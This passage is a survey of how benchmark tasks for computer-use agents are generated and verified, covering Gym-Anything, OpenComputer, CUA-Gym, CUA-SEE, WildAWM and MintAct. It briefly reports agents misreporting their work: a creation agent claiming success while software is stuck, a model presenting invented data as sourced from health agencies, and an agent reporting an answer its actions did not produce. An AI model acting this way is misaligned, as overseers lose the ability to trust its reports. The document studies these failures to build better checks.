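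OSWorld's verifiers check the final result, while OSWorld-Pro also changes the scoring by using an AI judge that reads the whole recording and decides whether the agent completed each sub-goal. An agent passes only if it completes every sub-goal that human annotators considered feasible. The judge agreed with the annotators on 94.1% of sub-goals. If its errors were independent, about 43% of tasks would contain at least one wrong judgement at 9.2 sub-goals per task, although many of these errors wouldn't change whether the agent passed.

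A comparison within OSWorld-Pro is more informative about generalisation. In 79 of the tasks, the agent works in a less common version of Linux or an unusual desktop interface. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 78.5% of these tasks and 76.1% of the 117 tasks with less common applications, so the first group doesn't seem much harder in general. MiniMax M3 completed only 10.1% of the first group and 40.2% of the second. That contrast is too large to be due to chance in the choice of tasks, and it suggests that unfamiliar systems are a particular problem for MiniMax M3. But the two groups contain different tasks, so running the same tasks in both an ordinary and an unusual version of Linux would be a stronger test.

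Researchers could control for the difficulty of a new task set by having the same people attempt the old and new tasks under the same conditions. If people completed 75% of the old tasks and 63% of the new ones, a 12-point drop in an agent's completion rate would not indicate poor generalisation. Wang and colleagues paid for more than 5,000 hours of human work, but the annotators labelled recordings of agents rather than performing the tasks.

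## Generating new test tasks

People take a long time to write test tasks that an agent's developers could not have used. A generated task is one that a program or an AI model writes instead. Filling in the blanks in a template adds little variety, and AI models that write whole tasks produce some faulty ones.

### New instances from random seeds

MiniWoB++, which Evan Liu and colleagues released in 2018, is a collection of about 100 small web-page tasks. One page shows several buttons and tells the agent to click the one labelled "Submit", for example, and a random seed determines the labels and their positions. AndroidWorld uses the same method in real phone apps. The inputs are a template, lists of possible values and a seed, and the software then works as follows:

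1. It uses the seed to pick a value for every blank.
2. It puts the values into the instruction.
3. It uses them to create the starting state, such as existing notes or contacts.
4. It gives them to the verifier as the expected result.

Filling a template with values produces a complete task instance. The verifier derives the expected answer from the same values as the instruction, so people write and test the verifier only once per template.

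With 100 file names, 100 texts and 100 phone numbers, the Markor template would produce a million instances. In all of them, the agent creates a note and sends its content by SMS, using the same two apps and the same menus. An agent that has learned this routine and copies the details from the instruction would pass every instance. Testing with new seeds therefore catches agents that memorised a particular answer, but not agents that memorised a procedure. Even millions of AndroidWorld instances come from only 116 templates, which limits the effective sample size.

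### New game levels in Procgen

Researchers once tested video game agents mostly on the levels used to train them. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI instead wrote a program that creates new levels. Their first game, CoinRun, appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The program lays out platforms, obstacles and enemies from a seed, and puts a coin at the far end.

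The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels from other seeds. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on unseen levels than on the training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the method to 16 games, called Procgen. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on the training levels.

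Those agents started with no knowledge of the games, while GUI agents start from models already exposed to a great deal of software, so the figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to them. But the experiment shows how to use a generator to measure generalisation directly, by varying the amount of training material and testing on newly generated tasks.

Procgen's unseen levels still follow the rules of a familiar game. The equivalent for a GUI agent is a familiar online shop with new products and a new layout, not a new program. Level-generating rules are also far easier to write for a game with a few kinds of obstacle than for accounting software. AI models that write code can move beyond familiar programs by setting up a different one for each group of tasks.

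### How Gym-Anything creates a task

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns existing software into test environments, and uses it to build CUA-World, a collection of 12,103 tasks in 200 programs.

The team chose the programs by economic importance. They used an AI model with web search to compile a catalogue of about 16,600 programs that people use at work, and combined it with US data on jobs and wages. About 3,400 programs could run without an online account, a paid licence or special hardware. The final 200 cover all 22 major groups of US occupations.

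For each program, a creation agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 writes one script to install it and another to load realistic data. The agent must start the program and save screenshots and logs as evidence, because it often reports success when the program is stuck in a set-up wizard or contains placeholder data. A separate audit agent checks the evidence and scripts against a list of requirements and reports any faults to the creation agent.

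In a comparison on ten programs, audits by a different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than audits by the model that had built it, though most of the extra problems were minor. In OpenELIS, a program for medical laboratories, the model that built the environment accepted its own patient data as realistic. The other model read the script and found that records were invented, although comments in the code attributed them to public health agencies.

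An agent then proposes five tasks per program and tries them out in the software. Gemini 3 Pro uses these as examples to write 75 more, without running anything. It receives all the earlier instructions for the program to avoid repeating them. One task for Aerobridge, a program for managing flights, is to calculate an operator's total flight time in October 2023 and save the number of minutes in a text file. The starting data contains two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, plus flights by other operators or in other months.

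Next, software starts each task that Gemini wrote, and a vision model checks whether the first screen fits the instruction. A similarity filter removes near-duplicates. The pipeline proposes 16,000 tasks, 80 per program, and discards about a quarter of them. In a test on ten programs, 88.9% of the tasks Gemini wrote with the five examples passed the first-screen check, compared with 55.2% of those it wrote without them.

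The first-screen check doesn't prove that anyone can complete the task. The team ran Kimi-K2.5 on about 10,000 tasks to collect solutions for training, with up to four attempts per task, and got only about 2,000 successful runs. The tasks with no successful run could be difficult, impossible or wrongly scored. People checked every task by hand in CUA-World-Long, a harder set of 200 tasks with one per program.

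To create the verifier, another agent extracts the right answer from the set-up scripts. For the Aerobridge task, this is 135 minutes, and the verifier accepts 133 to 137. A vision model writes a checklist and judges each item from the recording of the agent's run:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Nc_N

Here c is 1 for a completed item and 0 otherwise, and w is the number of points for that item. A second checklist covers shortcuts, and failing any item on it reduces the score to zero. Of about 3,000 runs, it flagged 21 high-scoring ones, 15 of them correctly. In one of these, an agent mistyped a number into a statistics program, which displayed a wrong result, but the agent reported the right answer.

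The checklist method matched human judgments on 93.3% of 60 runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of 84% to 97%. A vision model that gave a single verdict without a checklist matched them on 81.7%.

The last step divides the tasks into a training set and a test set. A language model rates the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 to 8, and the software links any pair with a rating of 4 or more. If task A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one group. Each group goes entirely into one set, so close copies can't end up in both.

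All 200 programs can still appear in both the training and test tasks, so the team ran a separate test of unseen software. They trained a small model on tasks from a quarter of the programs. The model's average score, out of 100, rose from 16.7 to 24.2 on new tasks in those programs, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 in the other 150. When the model trained on a quarter or half of the programs, its score on the unseen ones improved only 22% to 27% as much as it did with training on all 200. The AndroidWorld experiment held out five apps, too few to establish such a gap. With 150 unseen programs, one or two unusual ones can't produce the result. A larger model might transfer more, however.

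### Writing the verifier first

In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes and tests functions that read a program's internal state before any tasks are proposed. It does this for each of 33 desktop programs, for example through the program's database, its saved files or a browser's debugging interface. The pipeline then proposes tasks without using the list of functions, so that the list doesn't restrict the ideas. If a task's outcome can be read from the program's state but no function does so yet, the agent writes one. The pipeline produced 1,000 tasks, with an average of 6.9 checks per task.

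The team looked for verifier errors by having a strong agent attempt 450 easy tasks. An AI evaluator judged each run from the recording and the final state, and disagreed with the verifier on at least one point in 159 tasks. The verifier was wrong in 76 of these, or 17% of the 450. Automatic repair fixed 68 of the 76. People judged 120 other runs, and the verifiers' agreement with them rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. An AI judge that relied on the recordings agreed with people on only 95 of the 120 (79%).

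This seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that AI-written checking programs agreed with people on only 43.3% of runs. But those programs often couldn't read the files that agents had produced, and they hadn't gone through a comparable round of testing and repair. The AI judge in that study also had access to the correct answers. Together, the two studies suggest that testing a verifier matters more than whether it is a program or an AI judge.

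Comparing a verifier with an AI evaluator can't reveal errors that both make. If an instruction is ambiguous and both accept only the same interpretation, they will both fail an agent that follows a different one, and the comparison won't show a disagreement.

### Generators for training, testing or both

CUA-Gym, which produced Wang and colleagues' 32,112 training tasks, splits the work of creating each task between two agents. One builds the starting state and a correctly completed state. The other writes the verifier from the instruction and the two states, without access to the first agent's scripts. If one agent did both jobs, its verifier might check for the same construction steps rather than whether the task was complete. The pipeline repeats this process until the verifier can distinguish the two states. A stronger model then attempts the task to show that it is possible.

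*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) generates tasks for agents that call software functions instead of using a screen. Its pipeline plans a solution before it creates any data, builds the environment around that plan, and computes the correct answer from the finished environment. It can then make tasks harder by adding misleading records or leaving details out of the instruction.

*MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues at Apple, 2026) used coding agents to build imitation phones and desktops out of web pages, then trained models in these environments and tested them on held-out skills. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, which generates fictional people with jobs and contacts and fills their computers with several days of messages, purchases and files. WildAWM's tasks require an agent to combine use of the screen, typed commands and other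 software tools.

| Generator | Output | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Gym-Anything | 12,103 tasks in 200 programs | Training and testing |
| OpenComputer | 1,000 tasks in 33 programs | Testing, with support for training |
| CUA-Gym | 32,112 tasks in 110 environments | Training |
| AutoGym | 577 office tasks in two sets, plus smaller and separate sets | Training and testing |
| MintAct | Imitation phones and desktops with tasks | Training and testing |
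| WildAWM | 341 tasks on simulated personal computers | 308 for training, 33 for testing |

### Rewriting the test after every round

A generator can also make a test harder as agents improve. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CUA-SEE, which was used to rewrite all of a set of 100 OSWorld tasks four times. After each round, AI agents studied how three models had done and changed the tasks to require more steps, greater precision or more of the software's features, while keeping the core of each original task. They also rewrote the verifiers. Two other models took every test, but their results didn't influence the rewriting.

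The table shows published results averaged over all five models. Round 0 is the original set of tasks. An operation is one specific use of a program's feature, and the last column gives the number of operations that each round's tasks cover.

| Round | Average score | Tasks fully completed | Steps per task | Operations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6 | 77.6% | 19.5 | 127 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 27.4 | 235 |
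| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 32.7 | 311 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 37.4 | 391 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 39.3 | 464 |

The paper highlights a drop from 60.6 to 47.5 between rounds 1 and 4. Round 0 used OSWorld's own pass-or-fail verifiers, and the later rounds gave partial credit, so the fall between rounds 0 and 1 combines the effects of new tasks and new scoring. The number of operations covered grew 3.65 times from round 0 to round 4.

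Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, even after round 1. If a new agent scores 55 in round 4 and an older one scored 60 in round 1, the new agent is probably better, because the five original models lost an average of 13 points between those rounds. Changes in the verifiers can also move the scores. The verifiers agreed with people on 84.0% of 400 runs by one model, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. Every run also has a limit of 50 steps, which cuts off more runs as tasks get longer.

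The CUA-SEE team argues that the rounds are comparable because the programs, rating scales and validation rules stay fixed, and because the two models that didn't influence the rewriting declined about as much from round 1 to round 4 (12.7 points on average) as the other three (13.4 points). The similar declines are good evidence that the team didn't merely target the weaknesses of three models, but they don't put the rounds on one scale. Rerunning some of the same agents in every round would do that, at least roughly.

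### False difficulty

Broken tasks and hard tasks both produce low scores, so they can't be told apart by score alone. Noronha and colleagues generated 350 office tasks and classed a task as hard if an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 over eight attempts. Before repairs, 57% of the tasks were hard. The team then repaired what it could and dropped 70 tasks that were still inconsistent or impossible to verify. Of the remaining 280, 39% were hard. Much of the original difficulty came from faults, and results from the first version would have understated the agent's ability.

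WildAWM applies several tests to catch such faults. Each verifier must fail the untouched starting state, which rules out tasks that are already complete. Agents attempt each task six times, three times with a hint, and at least one attempt must succeed. The verifier's verdict must match those of two AI judges on all six attempts. The team also tells one judge that its verdict is wrong, and drops or revises the task if the judge changes its verdict.

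The team tested the value of these checks by removing one at a time and training a small model on the resulting tasks. The model's average score on four tests was 31.9 with all the checks, 24.1 without the starting-state check and 22.6 without the comparison of judges. The checks improved the training data in this experiment, but their value for a test is less certain because the team compared its final verifiers with AI judges and not with people. The verifiers and AI judges agreed on 95 of 100 runs.

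Using agents to filter tasks can also make a test unfair. WildAWM has three particular models attempt each task without hints, and rejects the task as too easy if all three attempts succeed. This filter is more likely to remove tasks that suit these models, which lowers those models' scores relative to others. Requiring at least one success has the opposite effect. Developers can avoid both biases by using people, or agents that won't take the test, to check whether tasks are possible.

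### Tasks unlike real work

When asked to write tasks for a program, an AI model tends to produce ones that demonstrate the program's features. In three programs that Aggarwal and colleagues examined, tasks written without the five example tasks were shorter and less like professional work. To make the tasks more realistic, the team used economic data to choose the software, loaded public datasets and had an agent try out the example tasks. They judged the improvement mostly by reading the tasks themselves, and nobody in the relevant occupations confirmed that they do such work.

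The choice of software is also skewed, because only about a fifth of the catalogue could run in an isolated test. When an important program required an account or a licence, the team substituted a similar one. CUA-Gym's imitation websites leave out logins, connections to other companies' services, network delays and rare server errors. An agent that does well on them could still get stuck when a real website logs it out halfway through a purchase.

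Asking people to rate generated tasks from their own profession would be a better check. Testers could also run the same agents on a small sample of real jobs and see whether the two sets of scores agree.

### The same generator on both sides

When one generator produces both the training and the test tasks, an agent can learn patterns specific to that generator, such as its page layouts, its most common kinds of instruction and the way information is hidden in its tasks. Removing duplicates doesn't prevent this. In the clearest example, Gao and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model in their synthetic environments. One was the original model, and the other had already been trained on recorded runs in AndroidWorld, OSWorld and other environments.

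| Test | Original model | Model with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic phone tasks | 26.9 → 45.6 | 43.1 → 51.9 |
| AndroidWorld | 47.6 → 60.3 | 63.8 → 59.8 |
| Synthetic desktop tasks | 39.3 → 67.9 | 50.0 → 66.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 33.9 → 38.6 | 42.6 → 39.4 |

The original model improved on every test, so it learned something useful in real software. But its gain on synthetic desktop tasks was six times as large as its gain on OSWorld-Verified. The other model gained 16.4 points on the synthetic desktop tasks but lost 3.2 on OSWorld-Verified. That loss and the four-point change on AndroidWorld could be due to chance. The model also improved on some other tests, including one for iPhones. Still, someone who saw only the synthetic scores would have concluded that it had become much better at using a desktop.

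The remedy is to test with tasks from another source, such as a different generator or human writers. The CUA-Gym models improved in a test of this kind on WebArena, whose websites and tasks came from other people.

### Outcomes that software can't check

Task generation is biased towards tasks that the verifier can check. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from their benchmark because code could not check every requirement. In a diagram, for example, a program can detect an arrow and two boxes but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects them. Seventeen is few compared with 1,000, but the bias is larger if the generator also rarely proposes such tasks. The team planned to publish the excluded tasks for use with AI judges, which would let others measure how differently agents perform on them.

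CUA-SEE keeps a task if its verifier can check at least part of the result, and records which parts it can't check. This keeps more kinds of work in the test, but an agent can get full marks on a task even if it fails the unchecked parts. In the 962 tasks that the team generated to diagnose particular models, the verifiers covered 92.5% of requirements. Having people judge a random sample of results would show how much the unchecked requirements inflate the scores.

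### Hidden similarity

Two generated tasks can have different wording and data but require the same steps. To address this, Gym-Anything groups similar tasks and keeps each group on one side of the split. The team checked a sample by hand and found that the method linked some unrelated tasks but missed few related ones. Testers could also resample these groups in a cluster bootstrap.

Comparing instructions is likely to miss some similar tasks, just as it misses some near-copies of test tasks in training data. Also comparing the actions in successful runs would catch more of these similar tasks.

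### Do generated tasks rank agents the same way?

Even if generated tasks are harder or easier than human-written ones, they could still rank agents correctly. Several studies report scores on both kinds of task for the same agents. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, calculated here from the published scores. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed.

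| Human-written tasks | Generated tasks | Agents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 OSWorld tasks | CUA-SEE, round 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | 7 | 0.86 |
| OSWorld-Verified | CUA-Gym | 6 | 0.60 |
| OSWorld-Verified | MintAct's synthetic desktop | 5 versions of one model | 0.10 |

The CUA-SEE result is the least surprising, since its tasks derive from the same 100 OSWorld tasks. In OpenComputer, the top four models on OSWorld-Verified are also the top four on the generated tasks, but GUI-OWL-1.5-8B falls from fifth (52.3%) to last (5.7%). Its developers may have tuned it for OSWorld, or it may have worked badly in OpenComputer's test software. The OSWorld-Verified scores come from other people's runs, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

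The CUA-Gym comparison in the WildAWM study uses the same harness for both sets. Five of the six models score between 82.7 and 84.5 on CUA-Gym, so their order could easily be due to chance. Adding two much weaker models from the same study raises the correlation to 0.83 but does not make the order of the leading models any more reliable. A high correlation across a wide range of ability is therefore poor evidence that generated tasks can identify the better of two similar agents.

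In MintAct, the version that ranks first on the synthetic desktop comes fourth of five on OSWorld-Verified. It had trained in synthetic environments from the same generator, unlike the two versions that lead on OSWorld-Verified. Generated tasks can therefore produce a very different ranking from human-written ones when only some of the agents have trained on the generator's output. To test whether the two kinds of task otherwise rank agents similarly, a study would need a dozen or more agents of similar ability that had never trained on that output. It would run them all in one harness on generated and human-written tasks for the same programs.

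### A procedure for a held-out generated test

The following procedure combines the safeguards above. It is for independent testers who want to compare several agents, including commercial ones whose training data is secret.

1. **Freeze the agents.** Record each model version, harness, prompt and setting, and allow no later changes. Fix the limits on steps and cost as well. On CUA-World-Long, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed rose from 3.0% to 27.5% when Aggarwal and colleagues removed a $5 limit and raised the maximum number of steps from 500 to 2,000.

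2. **Draw new material.** Start from a long list of suitable applications, published in advance, and select from it at random. A lottery result from after the freeze can serve as the seed, so that nobody can pick a favourable draw. Generate new templates in the selected applications, then fill in their blanks. For a claim about new applications, 50 applications with 20 tasks each are much better than ten with 100. Use at least two generators, preferably built on models from different companies, and add some human-written tasks for comparison.

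3. **Validate the tasks.** Check that every verifier rejects the untouched starting state, accepts a correctly completed one and rejects a few near misses. Have people, or agents that are not taking the test, complete the tasks. Group similar tasks and remove near-duplicates. Set the rules for dropping a task before any tested agent attempts it, and keep a record of what was dropped and why.

4. **Run the test.** Give every agent the same tasks within a few days, in fresh virtual machines with no access to the answers. The tasks remain unseen only for this first round, because commercial developers receive them during the runs.

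5. **Audit the verdicts.** Have people judge a random sample of passes and failures without knowing which agent produced them. If 12 of 200 verdicts are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is 3.5% to 10.2%. A two-point lead would then be too small to trust without checking the tasks on which the two agents differ.

6. **Publish the results.** Release the tasks, verifiers, recordings and rejected tasks. Report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar applications and for each generator. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole applications if the claim is about new software.

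7. **Retire the tasks.** Once they are public, they no longer count as held-out, so the next test needs a new draw. Running two or three of the old agents on it as well shows whether the new tasks are harder.
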